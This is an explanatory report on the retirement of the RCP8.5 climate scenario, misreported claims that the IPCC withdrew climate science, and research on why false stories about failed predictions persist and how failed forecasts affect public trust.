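The IPCC had not admitted anything. It said in a statement on 20 May that news reports had wrongly attributed the ScenarioMIP paper to it, and that it doesn't own the scenarios. Trump was partly right about the UN, since Carbon Brief describes the World Climate Research Programme as a UN body too. The public also had some reason to think the scenarios were the IPCC's, because its last two assessments used RCP8.5 and SSP5-8.5 for the top of their temperature ranges.

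The more serious mistake is calling the projections "wrong". Emissions have not followed RCP8.5, so the projections based on it have not been tested. The same paper also dropped a scenario with rapid cuts in emissions. If dropping a scenario meant admitting a failed forecast, scientists would have to have predicted both very high emissions and rapid cuts, which contradict each other.

Trump's own White House had described RCP8.5 more accurately a year earlier. An executive order of May 2025 called it "a worst-case scenario based on highly unlikely assumptions" and said scientists had warned that it was misleading to present it as a likely outcome. The order fairly criticized how federal agencies had used the scenario. But if RCP8.5 was a worst case that scientists warned against treating as likely, the fact that it didn't happen doesn't show that their predictions failed.

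Trump went further on 23 November, the day after the COP31 climate summit ended without an overall agreement. He wrote that activists' climate science "has now been debunked, withdrawn, and taken down by the UN IPCC", according to Raw Story's *'GONE! GONE! GONE!' Trump posts baffling climate rant saying science was 'withdrawn'* (2026). He added that the organisation that had published the projections as "settled science" had found them unreliable.

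Yandell (2026), in *Trump Incorrectly Claims 'Extreme' Climate Science Was 'Debunked'*, replied for FactCheck.org that this "did not happen" and that Trump was most likely distorting the new scenarios again. News Made Clear's *Has the IPCC withdrawn earlier climate research?* (2026) found the summary of the IPCC's latest full assessment still online, including the results for SSP5-8.5. Zeke Hausfather, a lead author of the next assessment, wrote that he wasn't aware of the panel having withdrawn any climate science. The panel hasn't finished that assessment, so it hasn't yet reached a verdict on the new scenarios or the old ones.

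The claim in May was that one specific scenario was wrong. The November version did not specify a scenario, so a reader could take it to cover all of climate science, although nothing had happened since May to justify broadening the claim.

Other outlets repeated the mistake about who was responsible. Fox News said the scenario had been developed under the IPCC, and the New York Post wrote that the panel had "quietly adjusted" its scenarios, even though the process included two webinars and two rounds of public comment. In an article mocking Trump for getting the basics wrong, Raw Story said the IPCC had decided in May to retire RCP8.5.

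### "Business as usual"

Calling RCP8.5 "business as usual" was a mistake, and critics had pointed it out long before Trump did. In 2020 Hausfather and Glen Peters argued in *Nature* that the label was misleading, and Pielke and Ritchie made much the same complaint. Van Vuuren agrees that it was "incorrect" and says that RCP8.5 has "never been a likely outcome".

RCP8.5 began as a high-emissions example of a world without climate policy. Researchers studying floods or harvests, who were not experts on coal, needed one scenario to represent "no policy" and chose the one with the biggest effects. "No policy" then became "business as usual", which reporters turned into "if we carry on as we are". By then, people were treating a scenario from the top tenth of the no-policy range as the world's expected future, even though governments already had some climate policies.

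The scenarios' creators had tried to prevent this misunderstanding. Media Matters' *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision to attack climate* quotes a 2019 Carbon Brief article, which says they stressed that "no likelihood or preference is attached" to any of the scenarios. The Carbon Brief article blamed the misunderstanding on "a breakdown in communication" between energy modelers and climate modelers.

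Plumer and Niiler say in a New York Times report on the retirement of RCP8.5 that thousands of climate studies have prominently cited the scenario over the past decade. Citing it was not a mistake, and many of those studies also used lower scenarios. FactCheck.org notes that officials in Trump's first administration criticised the National Climate Assessment, a US government report, for relying on the most extreme scenario, although it had used several. But a study that put the damage under RCP8.5 in its headline and called the scenario "business as usual" was forecasting emissions, and it is fair to criticise the study for that forecast.

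### What defenders say

Defenders of RCP8.5 have good reasons for using it, though none justifies the label. A large forcing makes a model's response easier to distinguish from random year-to-year variation. Van Vuuren and colleagues expect modellers to need more repeated runs to tell the low scenarios apart, because they differ so little. Some risks appear only at high levels of warming, and an engineer designing a sea wall has good reason to ask about the worst case.

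Some scientists also argued that RCP8.5 still matched the total carbon dioxide emitted so far. That can be true even when yearly emissions are well below the scenario's. Suppose real emissions are 30 billion tonnes a year for fifteen years, and a scenario matches them for the first ten years, then rises by 1 billion tonnes each year for the last five. In the final year the scenario is 17% too high, but its fifteen-year total is only about 3% too high. Warming depends largely on total emissions, so RCP8.5 was a reasonable input for studies of the near future. It was much less reasonable as a guide to 2100, because the gap between the scenario and real emissions keeps widening. Most of the alarming headlines were about 2100.

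The strongest defence is that lower emissions don't rule out high warming. The IAMC's *Scenarios for CMIP7*, a notice from the consortium of teams that build the scenarios, says warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 under the new High scenario. The climate may be more sensitive to greenhouse gases than the central estimate implies, and warming may release extra carbon dioxide and methane from the land and sea. Earlier model runs mostly left out that extra carbon dioxide because modellers fixed the total concentration in the atmosphere in advance. In most of the new runs, the models will calculate the concentration from emissions, which may widen the range of results. Van Vuuren told FactCheck.org that temperatures had recently risen much faster than in his group's scenarios, though nobody yet knows what that means.

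Three climate scientists made a related argument on the Climate Brink blog on 18 May. They wrote that the damage in the old RCP8.5 studies remains "very much in play" because certain risks at a given level of warming now look greater than they used to. Those studies are therefore still useful for showing what a given level of warming would do, such as whether a crop fails at 4°C. But reaching 4°C by 2100 would now take both very high emissions and an unusually sensitive climate, so it should be presented as a risk to insure against rather than as the expected outcome.

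### Whose error was it?

Retiring the highest emissions scenario does not show that climate modellers made an error. They calculated how much a given forcing would warm the world, and those calculations should be judged against measured temperatures.

The scenario's builders are harder to clear of error. Chris Smith, who co-wrote the new paper, told Carbon Brief that RCP8.5 "wasn't an implausible future" in 2010 and that "we've now made it an implausible future" by changing the course of emissions. *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario* (King 2026) also credits climate action, and an opinion piece in Common Dreams warns that people can mistake an averted disaster for an invented one. But the three scientists on Climate Brink concede that a tripling of emissions may never have been particularly plausible, even in 2011, though they think a doubling was. If they are right,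 the world avoided a bad outcome, but one less severe than RCP8.5, and the scenario's builders set the top of the range too high. That would be a fairly mild misjudgement about coal and economics, since the builders said they were exploring the extreme.

Most of the blame belongs to the researchers who called the scenario "business as usual", and to the reviewers, editors and journalists who didn't correct it. Some of them were climate scientists, so experts share responsibility for the mistake. The mistake is a reason to distrust a study that presents the damage under RCP8.5 as what will happen by 2100, but not to doubt that carbon dioxide warms the planet or that the current course leads to 2.5 to 3°C of warming.

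The new Medium scenario could be mistaken for a prediction, as RCP8.5 was. Van Vuuren tells journalists that the world is roughly following Medium, while his paper warns readers not to treat it as the "most likely" scenario. RCP8.5's developers published a similar warning.

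## Why do false stories about old predictions survive correction?

False stories about old predictions survive correction partly because repetition makes a claim easier to believe, a correction rarely removes all of a claim's influence, and people remember claims longer than they remember who made them. Psychologists have shown these effects with trivia, invented news reports and climate claims in general. They have studied claims about past predictions far less, so applying their findings to the global cooling story involves some guesswork.

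### How many people believe the cooling story

In a Yale survey of 2,030 American adults in the summer of 2010, 35% said it was "definitely true" or "probably true" that most scientists in the 1970s were predicting an ice age (Leiserowitz, Smith and Marlon, 2010, *Americans' Knowledge of Climate Change*). Only 19% said global warming wasn't happening, so at least 16% believed the story while accepting global warming or being unsure about it.

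A similar share, 37%, said that computer models were too unreliable to predict the future climate. The cooling story may not explain this, because the two groups could contain different people, and plenty of people distrust computer models without having heard that story. The survey is also sixteen years old. For each sceptical claim, between 19% and 47% of respondents said they didn't know whether it was true.

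### Repetition

The illusory truth effect is people's tendency to find a statement more believable because they have seen it before. Psychologists first reported it in 1977 and have reproduced it many times since. The usual explanation is that a familiar statement is easier to read, and people mistake that ease for a sign of truth.

In *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers*, Jiang, Schwarz and colleagues (2024) tested whether people resist the effect of repetition when a claim contradicts something they firmly believe. They ran two online experiments with Americans, most of whom accepted climate science. Participants first read a list of statements for eight seconds each. Some statements fitted the views of climate scientists, some fitted those of sceptics, and the rest were about the weather. After 15 minutes of other tasks, participants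 rated a longer list for truth on a scale from 1 to 6. They had already seen half of these statements, and the researchers varied which half so that every statement was new to some people and familiar to others.

The table shows how people who accepted climate science rated the sceptical claims, on average. The effect size, d, is the average change divided by a measure of how much people vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

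| Group | New claims | Claims seen once before | Effect size (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, 47 people | 2.88 | 3.37 | 0.42 |
| Second experiment, 110 people | 3.18 | 3.78 | 0.49 |
| The 36 "Alarmed" people in the second experiment | 2.97 | 3.50 | 0.39 |

The "Alarmed" are the most worried of the six groups that a standard questionnaire about climate change sorts people into. In the second experiment, one earlier reading moved the average rating from the false side of the scale's midpoint (3.5) to the true side.

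Participants still rated the scientists' claims as truer overall, so their beliefs did affect their ratings. Jiang and colleagues say that repetition raised belief in both kinds of claim by a similar amount. But the increase was somewhat larger for the scientists' claims in both experiments, and the samples were so small that they could easily miss a real difference. The researchers also discarded almost half of the responses to the first experiment because people had looked up the answers or failed a check for bots. Half of the sceptical statements in that experiment were true, so the result shows that repetition raises belief in unwelcome claims, whether or not they are false.

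Fifteen minutes is short compared with how long the cooling story has lasted. Reading a trivia statement once can still raise belief in it a month later, but Jiang and colleagues say it isn't known whether this also happens with claims people disagree with. Their main analyses also pool all the sceptical claims, so the effect sizes above aren't specific to claims about old forecasts. If the effect does extend to those claims, it would have helped the cooling story, which columnists, senators and a president have repeated for decades. Even the team that produced the 2008 count of papers had misremembered the period.

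### What a correction leaves behind

In 1994 the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert asked people to read a series of messages about a warehouse fire. An early message suggested that someone had carelessly stored flammable materials in a closet, and a later one retracted this. When then asked questions such as what could have caused the explosions, many people still mentioned the flammable materials. *Comparing the use of open and closed questions for Web-based measures*, which describes the experiment, notes that this happens even when people demonstrably remember the correction.

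Corrections usually help, according to *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, but people who read a false claim and its correction often rely on the claim more than people who never saw it. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. One explanation is that readers build a mental picture of what happened and don't fully revise it, and *The continued influence effect and situation models* presents evidence for this. On this account, if a story blames a fire on flammable materials and a correction says there were none, the fire no longer has a cause, so readers go back to the version that made sense.

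Misinformation still influences people after it is corrected, but on average the effect is small. In a 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies with 6,527 participants, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found a remaining influence equal to a correlation of about 0.05, where zero would mean that the correction had worked completely. Corrections worked less well when people had already heard the claim several times, when the correction came late, and when the claim came from a credible source. All three conditions often apply to the cooling story, which many people heard repeatedly from a newspaper they trusted, years before they saw any correction.

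The argument from failed predictions depends on what people think of the forecasters, which is more like an opinion of a person than an explanation of a fire. The evidence that retracted claims keep influencing such opinions is less clear. *Did he or didn't he* (2025) describes three experiments in which participants read 27 statements about a man called John. For some participants, one statement accused him of something bad, such as an affair with his best friend's wife, and some of these participants later read a retraction. The experiments gave mixed evidence on whether the retracted accusation still counted against him. So a person who learns that there was no cooling consensus may well stop holding it against climatologists.

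### Forgetting who said it

In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss, psychologists at Yale, gave students articles arguing one side or the other of questions such as whether atomic submarines were feasible. The text for each side was the same for everyone, but some students thought it came from a source they trusted, such as the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and others thought it came from one they didn't, such as the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. Immediately afterwards, the trusted sources had changed opinions about three times as much. Four weeks later the difference had disappeared, because the trusted sources had lost some of their influence and the distrusted ones had gained some.

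The students may still have remembered the source. When Hovland and Herbert Kelman ran a similar experiment in 1953, reminding people who had spoken brought back the difference between trusted and distrusted speakers. People seem to have stopped connecting the claim with its source, though they could still do so when prompted. Later researchers found that distrusted sources gained influence over time mainly when people learned about the source after taking in the message, as happens when someone reads a fact check after the original story.

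Someone who read about cooling in Newsweek or Time fifty years ago may now remember only that people were predicting an ice age, and assume those people were scientists. Writers made the same mistake in print when they cited magazines as evidence of what climatologists believed. This explanation of how honest people misremember the 1970s is plausible, but an experiment with students on the topic of submarines can't confirm it.

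### Why a clipping is hard to answer

Anyone can check a claim that the Earth is cooling now against this year's temperatures. Checking what scientists expected in 1975 means reading many old journals and deciding which papers to include. Few people can rely on memory instead. Someone who was 18 when Newsweek published its article is about 70 now, and is much more likely to have read the magazine than the journals.

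Critics can produce a newspaper clipping that is usually genuine, and a fact-checker has to concede this before arguing that it misrepresents the field. *Identifying Flawed Reasoning in Contrarian Claims about Climate Change* (Flack, Cook and colleagues, 2026) describes this technique as paltering, which means using true statements to give a misleading impression. Its example is a report about one growing glacier that ignores the many shrinking ones. That report can be answered by measuring glaciers today, but the reply to an old headline about an ice age is a count of scientific papers, which looks much less like proof.

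A fact-checker who claims that no scientist expected cooling would also be wrong, because George Kukla forecast it. A reader who later finds that forecast has good reason to distrust the fact-checker.

### How common the argument is

Attacks on climate science and the people who work on it are among the most common arguments that critics make. In the largest count of its time, Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, collected 255,449 documents published between 1998 and 2020 by 20 conservative think tanks and 33 contrarian blogs. Volunteers labelled a sample of paragraphs by the claim each one made, and the researchers used the labels to train software that sorted the rest into five broad categories:

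- global warming isn't happening
- humans aren't causing it
- its effects aren't bad
- solutions won't work
- climate science or the climate movement is unreliable.

The last category was the largest on the blogs throughout. At the think tanks, it was about as common as attacks on solutions until 2008, when attacks on solutions became more common. Challenges to models, data and the scientific consensus made up roughly 10% of claims there. From 2005 the think tanks put more effort into accusing scientists, campaigners, journalists and politicians of alarmism, bias or corruption.

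There is some doubt about the labelling because the volunteers came from Skeptical Science, a website that rebuts climate sceptics, and they recognised test paragraphs with no contrarian claim only half the time. However, at least three people labelled each paragraph, and the researchers corrected clear errors in the set they used to test the software. The finished software was good at recognising paragraphs without a contrarian claim.

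Skeptical Science's *New paper about detecting climate misinformation on Twitter/X* summarises an analysis of five million tweets from 2022, in which more than half of the contrarian claims attacked climate scientists, campaigners or others involved in the issue. In *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026) found a different emphasis in Congress, where a growing share of speeches from 1994 to 2023 criticised the cost of climate solutions. Republicans were about 12 times as likely as Democrats to make contrarian claims.

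None of these figures measures how often people say that past predictions failed, because the list of claims behind them has no separate entry for that claim. A post about Newsweek could count as an attack on the media, one about Paul Ehrlich as an attack on environmentalists, and one about an old temperature projection as an attack on models. The list does include "heading into an ice age", but Flack and colleagues found that this entry mostly covers people who expect cooling now. The 2021 software also couldn't separate attacks on models from other attacks on the science, because the researchers had too few examples to train it to make that distinction.

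Software can also put such claims in the wrong category. In *ClimateSense at ClimateCheck 2026* (Ehrhart, Burel and Troncy, 2026), a language model sorted claims using much the same list. One claim was that global warming might be less severe than models had predicted. The people who prepared the data had labelled this an attack on the science, but the language model classed it as a claim that the climate isn't very sensitive to carbon dioxide.

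Flack and colleagues come closest to examining the argument itself. They took 46 claims from the 2021 list, set out the usual argument for each as premises and a conclusion, and found faulty reasoning in all 46. The usual argument for "models are unreliable" was that models' predictions don't match observations. To make the conclusion follow, Flack and colleagues added the unstated premise that any mismatch means the models are wrong, then rejected it as an oversimplification.

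That is a fair criticism of anyone who reasons that way. But the researchers considered only arguments meant to prove their conclusions with certainty, and replaced any example that offered only probable support. A moderate critic who says that a poor record is some reason to discount the next forecast is making a probable argument, so the result of 46 out of 46 doesn't apply to him.

### What corrections and warnings achieve

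A writer who wants to correct the cooling story can say what the story is. Jiang and colleagues advise communicators not to repeat false claims, which raises the worry that every correction spreads the myth it corrects, but the evidence on corrections is more reassuring. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* describes an experiment in which 588 American adults read climate misinformation and then a correction that began with the myth, began with the facts, or gave only the facts. This experiment had no uncorrected group, so it couldn't show how much correction helped, but over the whole series of experiments the format made little difference.

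Explaining how a false claim arose doesn't seem to help much either. In two experiments, *Does explaining the origins of misinformation* found no evidence that corrections worked better when they attributed the claim to an honest mistake or a deliberate deception than when they simply called it false. Explaining the history of the Newsweek article may therefore not be enough to correct the false story, although the experiments used an invented news report, which is a poor substitute for something people remember reading.

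Flack and colleagues favour corrections that explain why an inference is faulty. In experiments they cite, these corrections worked whether people saw them before or after the misinformation, while misinformation that came later could cancel out a purely factual correction. For example, a correction could explain that a magazine headline isn't a survey of scientists. That explanation would also apply to other headlines, unlike a factual correction about one article.

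Another approach is to warn people in advance, which psychologists call inoculation. An early trial looked promising. In 2017 Sander van der Linden and colleagues told Americans that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. They also showed some of them a real petition whose organisers claim that more than 31,000 American scientists reject this. Over 2,000 people estimated the level of scientific agreement before and after:

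| What participants saw | Average change in their estimate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The 97% figure | +20 |
| The petition | −9 |
| The 97% figure, then the petition | About 0 |
| The 97% figure with a general warning about misleading tactics, then the petition | +6.5 |
| The 97% figure with a detailed warning about the petition, then the petition | +13 |

The detailed warning preserved about two thirds of the benefit, but it addressed the specific petition that people were about to see. Anyone writing such a warning usually won't know what critics will claim next.

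In a later, harder test, *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries*, Spampatti and colleagues (2023) showed 6,816 people real disinformation about climate science and policy, after first trying six kinds of protective message. These covered scientific agreement, trust in scientists, transparent communication, the morality of climate action, accuracy and positive emotions. On a scale similar to Cohen's d, the disinformation reduced belief in climate change by 0.16, the ability to spot disinformation by 0.14, environmentally friendly behaviour by 0.24, and positive feelings about climate action by 0.33. They found "almost no evidence" that any message protected people, and every protective effect was below 0.20.

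The two results are compatible, because a warning about one known claim can work well even if a general message does little against a mixture of claims. For stories about past predictions, this suggests warning people about a specific story, such as the supposed consensus on global cooling, or about a specific trick, such as leaving out the "if" in a conditional prediction.

In 2025 Rakoen Maertens and colleagues reported five experiments with 11,759 people, in which the protective effects of written and video warnings about misinformation could last for a month, and reminders helped to prolong them. The effects of online games faded faster. A month would cover an election campaign or a climate summit, but the cooling story comes back every few years. Flack and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Lieu and colleagues, in which misinformation polarised people most when it attacked climate scientists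 or climate solutions. Claims about failed predictions often attack climate scientists.

Messages about scientific agreement clearly change what people think scientists believe, but have much less effect on what people themselves believe. In a 2024 study, Bojana Večkalov and colleagues tested the 97% message on 10,527 people in 27 countries. It improved their estimates of scientific agreement with an effect size of 0.47, close to medium, but the effect on their own belief in climate change was only 0.06 to 0.10, and the message did not directly increase support for public action. In the United States, the share of people who say that most scientists think global warming is happening rose from 39% in Yale's 2010 survey to 58% in November 2025, according to NCSE's *Climate Change in the American Mind*. Nobody knows how much of that rise came from such messages.

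These trials measured views about the climate, about scientific agreement today or about the reliability of news, but not beliefs about what scientists used to predict. If someone thinks that scientists were equally united about cooling, telling them that scientists agree today doesn't address that belief, and might even remind them of it. The direct reply is to tell them what the journals of the 1970s contained, and researchers could test this cheaply. They could ask people what scientists predicted in the 1970s, show half of them the count of papers, and a month later ask everyone the same question again, along with how much they trust a current forecast.

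## Do failed forecasts lower trust in later ones?

Failed forecasts usually lower trust in the forecaster, but in most experiments the loss is modest, and people who trust warnings less don't always stop acting on them. The best evidence comes from weather forecasting, where researchers can compare what forecasters said with what happened. Evidence on scientific projections is more limited and comes largely from the COVID-19 pandemic. The climate evidence is mostly opinion surveys, which can't separate cause from effect.

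### False alarms in the laboratory

The false alarm effect, which psychologists also call the cry wolf effect, occurs when people trust warnings less, or respond to them less, after events they were warned about did not happen. LeClerc and Joslyn tested it on 354 students in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). The details are in LeClerc's doctoral dissertation, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014).

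Each student ran an imaginary road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Every night the student saw a temperature forecast and either paid $1,000 in play money to salt the roads or risked a $5,000 penalty if it froze. Most students also got advice from a computer program, and the researchers varied how readily it recommended salt. A false alarm was a night when the program recommended salt but the temperature stayed above freezing.

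| Program advised salt if the chance of freezing was at least | Nights with advice to salt | False alarms | Average trust (1 to 6) | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56 | 38 (68%) | 2.33 | 1.05 |
| 20% | 45 | 29 (64%) | 2.63 | 1.16 |
| 30% | 30 | 18 (60%) | 2.74 | 1.17 |
| 40% | 15 | 8 (53%) | 2.76 | 1.00 |

A compliance score of 1.00 means that students matched the advice no more often than students who never saw it.

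Trust was lower among students who got more false alarms. The gap between the top and bottom rows is 0.43 points, a little under half a standard deviation. LeClerc and Joslyn considered the effect moderate, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests*. But the students with the fewest false alarms followed the advice least. Their program recommended salt so rarely that it missed 11 of the 18 freezing nights. Among students who got advice without probabilities, cutting the false alarm rate from 64% to 60% did not significantly change trust or compliance.

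False alarms weren't the only reason for distrust. Even the most trusting group averaged below the middle of the scale, and students who got a temperature forecast with no advice rated it at 2.37.

A warning can be good advice even if the event it warns of doesn't happen. Salting costs $1,000 and a freeze without salt costs $5,000, so salting is worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing is above 20%. On nights with a 25% chance, advice to salt is therefore sound but will look wrong three times out of four. Among students whose program used the 20% threshold, adding the chance of freezing to the advice raised compliance from 1.11 to 1.20. Trust rose from 2.42 to 2.83, though that difference could be due to chance.

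An earlier experiment in LeClerc's dissertation is more relevant to old failures. When students saw a long run of inaccurate forecasts before a run of more accurate ones, their trust didn't recover. If people treat scientists the same way, an early failure could do lasting damage to trust. But the students were playing a computer game, so the experiment can't show whether people would hold a failure against a forecaster for decades.

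### Tornado warnings

American tornado warnings are an especially useful case outside the laboratory, because roughly 70% of them are false alarms and people see the results for themselves. In *False Alarms and Missed Events*, Ripberger, Silva and colleagues (2015) combined a large regional survey with the National Weather Service's archives of warnings and tornadoes. People's impressions of the warnings' accuracy partly reflected their area's real record. Those who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the service less, and people who trusted it less were less likely to say they would take shelter. These results fit the false alarm effect, in which real errors lead to distrust and distrust leads to inaction, although the survey asked about a hypothetical warning.

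Trainor and colleagues (2015) asked people what they had done during real warnings. Residents of counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have protected themselves. But their estimates of the ratio were unrelated to the actual ratio, so it is unclear how the false alarms influenced them.

Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, got a different result from four surveys of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States. Neither a county's actual false alarm ratio nor the number of warnings predicted whether its residents took protective action. Residents overestimated the warnings' accuracy. Those who perceived more false alarms were more likely to act, the reverse of what a cry wolf effect would produce. Perhaps people who follow the weather closely both notice more false alarms and take warnings more seriously.

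Deaths and injuries are stronger evidence than survey answers. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter analysed American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more casualties where the local false alarm ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio was associated with 12 to 29% more deaths. However, places with many false alarms may be more dangerous for other reasons that the analysis missed.

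Research on hurricanes is mixed too. LeClerc cites one study in which earlier false alarms contributed to residents' decisions not to evacuate, and another in which most people who had evacuated unnecessarily would evacuate again.

The laboratory results and the casualty figures make it hard to dismiss the false alarm effect, but many people evidently tolerate a lot of false alarms. How this applies to climate is less clear. A family in Oklahoma knows within the hour whether a tornado came, whereas most people learn about a failed climate prediction from somebody who wants to publicize it. Fischbeck, who collected old predictions of climate catastrophe with Rode, invokes the boy who cried wolf in *The risks of communicating extreme climate forecasts*, but their collection can't show that anybody's trust fell. Rode's advice to get small predictions right first, so that people will believe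 the big ones, still seems sensible.

### Projections during the pandemic

During the COVID-19 pandemic, researchers could study scientific projections that changed within weeks. In May and June 2020, Kreps and Kriner ran five survey experiments on more than 6,000 American adults for *Model Uncertainty, Political Contestation, and Public Trust in Science* (2020). Participants read different messages about models of the epidemic, then answered questions about using the models to guide policy and about science in general.

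In the short run, messages that dwelt on the worst outcomes raised support for using COVID-19 models by 21%, according to *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), a summary from Cornell University. Most of the gain came from people who knew less about science. Dolan (2020) reports in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models — but not Republican criticism — erodes public trust* that messages acknowledging uncertainty were less persuasive.

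Kreps and Kriner also tested what happened when participants learned that scientists had reversed a projection. Dolan writes that reversals were associated with lower public trust in science. Kreps and Kriner are more cautious in their abstract, writing that reversals "may temper" the gains from playing down uncertainty "or even reduce scientific trust". In the reversal they tested, deaths were higher than scientists had first estimated. By contrast, most of the failures that critics of climate science collect are forecasts of disasters that never came, and people may forgive a forecaster more easily for being too gloomy than for being too hopeful.

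It also mattered who criticised the models. A disparaging quotation from Andrew Cuomo, New York's Democratic governor, cut support for using them by 13%. Criticism from Republicans had little effect overall, apparently because people expected it. Among Democrats, it seemed to increase support. If climate opinion works the same way, President Trump's speech to the United Nations may have changed fewer minds than a climate scientist's admission of a mistake would.

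### Does stating uncertainty protect a forecaster?

Forecasters who give probabilities can be right and still look wrong, since an event with a 20% chance happens one time in five. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark asked 291 people to imagine an erupting volcano. A volcanologist described the chance of the lava travelling 3.5 kilometres as "unlikely", as a "20% likelihood", or with both the word and the number. Participants rated the expert's knowledge and trustworthiness from 1 to 5, then rated the expert again after learning that the lava had gone that far.

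The volcanologist lost credibility whatever the wording, but lost the most after saying only "unlikely" and the least after giving only the number. Putting the number in brackets after the word damaged credibility significantly more than giving the number alone. Jenkins and colleagues suggest that "unlikely" makes people focus on the event not happening, so they are more surprised when it does. In earlier research, people also tended to use the word for outcomes that had never occurred.

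In a second experiment, about floods and forest fires, experts who used numbers again lost less credibility than those who used words. A third compared "20%" with ranges of 10–30% and 15–25%, and found no significant difference. Numbers didn't prevent the loss of credibility, however. In the third experiment, where every forecast was numerical, participants who were less comfortable with numbers lowered their rating of the expert by about one point out of five after the forest fire. The choice between words and numbers had no significant effect on whether people would evacuate or how much they would pay for insurance.

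This advice may not help much with climate science's famous failures, most of which were forecasts that something would happen. In a related study, Jenkins and colleagues found no difference between formats when a "likely" event did not happen.

Giving a range with an estimate seems to limit the loss of confidence when later results are worse than the estimate but still within the range. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns tested this on 2,165 British adults in December 2020 in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*. Everyone read an estimate of the safety or effectiveness of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine, and some also saw a range around it. Everyone then saw new data that were worse than the estimate but just within the range. Those who had seen the range lost less confidence in the vaccine, and seeing it had not significantly reduced their belief in the original estimate. However,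 the experiment measured confidence in the vaccine, not in the people who had made the estimate.

In two experiments on climate projections, reported in 2016, Joslyn and LeClerc found that people trusted the projections more when they came with a range of uncertainty. They didn't test what happened to that trust once a projection had failed. Ranges can also have a drawback. Stedtnitz and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Morton and colleagues in which people were less willing to take environmental action after seeing the probability of extreme weather as a range.

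People's existing beliefs may explain some of these differences. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, proposed that admitting uncertainty lowers trust in a source more when the evidence fits what people already believe. Giving a range around a warming projection might then increase a sceptic's trust but reduce a campaigner's.

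### Trust in climate scientists

Viktoria Cologna and colleagues (2025) surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries and found moderately high trust in scientists, averaging 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5. Using the same survey, Omid Ghasemi and colleagues found that people trusted climate scientists slightly less than scientists in general.

*Political polarization of trust in science* (2026) argues that changes in trust during the pandemic continued a long-running political divide rather than a general collapse of confidence. If failed forecasts reduced everyone's trust equally, we might expect a more even decline. But the uneven decline is only weak evidence against the idea that failed forecasts lower trust, because people on different political sides hear about different failures.

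In 2023 the Pew Research Center interviewed 32 Americans who saw no urgency about climate change, and found that talk of a "crisis" tended to make them suspicious. But the reasons people give in interviews may not be what led them to their views. Someone who mentions the predicted ice age may have lost trust in scientists because of it, or may have found it a useful argument for a view they already held.

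Larger surveys have the same problem. Suppose a pollster finds that people who can name a failed climate prediction trust climate scientists less. The failures may have caused the distrust, or people who already distrust scientists may remember failures better and check claims of failure less carefully. A favourite radio host may also have both told them about the failures and encouraged the distrust.

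Distrust can affect which failed forecasts people remember, so a link between remembered failures and distrust doesn't show that the failures lowered trust. In an invented example, a thousand people read an article that lists five failed forecasts and five accurate ones, and it changes nobody's trust. A month later, those who distrusted scientists from the start remember four of the failures, while the others remember one. A poll taken then would find a strong link between remembered failures and distrust. People's memories of a record can also differ from the record itself. Lim and colleagues found no correlation between the false alarm ratios that residents perceived and the actual ratios in their counties.

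Interviewing the same people several times would show whether the memory or the distrust came first. Even then, an election campaign between two interviews could change both.

### The missing experiment

Researchers can avoid this problem by choosing at random who hears about a failed forecast. Two teams did something close to this during the pandemic.

*A brief forewarning intervention overcomes negative effects of salient changes in COVID-19 guidance* (Gretton, Meyers and colleagues, 2021) describes the first experiment, by Rafkin and colleagues. In April 2020, Rafkin's team reminded some Americans that Donald Trump had played down the virus, then showed all the participants the latest death projection from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency. Those who had read the reminder changed their own estimates less in response to the projection and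 trusted the government less.

So a reminder of past statements can weaken belief in a new forecast. The president had made the statements and the agency the forecast, so people seem to have held one source's record against another, much as critics hold Newsweek's record against climatologists. But the agency was part of Trump's government, so it wasn't unreasonable to connect the two. Gretton and colleagues add that the reminder may have worked because Trump's early statements clashed with what people could see for themselves, not because he had changed his position.

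In their second study, Gretton and colleagues had 1,399 Americans read short passages about COVID-19 guidance. Some read that officials had recommended masks months earlier and still did, while others read that officials had advised against masks and then changed their minds. Both statements were true, but they described different months in 2020.

On a scale from 1 to 7, people who read about changes in the officials' advice rated the officials' expertise at 4.91 and their trustworthiness at 4.80. People who read about consistency gave ratings of 5.30 and 5.17. Selecting which past advice to mention can therefore affect trust even when the statements are true. Nobody read a neutral version, so some of the gap may exist because reading about consistency raised trust.

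Giving people a 98-word explanation beforehand of how advice changes as evidence improves eliminated the gap between officials who had changed their advice and those who had been consistent, partly by lowering the ratings of consistent officials. Their expertise was rated 5.01 with the explanation and 5.30 without it, while the expertise of officials who had changed their advice was rated 5.09 with it and 4.91 without it.

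None of these experiments gave people a false story about an old scientific prediction and then measured their belief in a new one. To do that, researchers could assign people at random to read one of the following:

- nothing about past predictions
- the false story that climate scientists in the 1970s agreed the world would cool
- the same story, followed by a correction
- an account of a forecast that scientists really made and that failed, such as Maslowski's forecast of ice-free Arctic summers by 2013.

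Everyone would then see a new projection, perhaps of global temperature over the next five years, and make their own estimate, with a small payment for accuracy. A month later they would do the same with a different projection.

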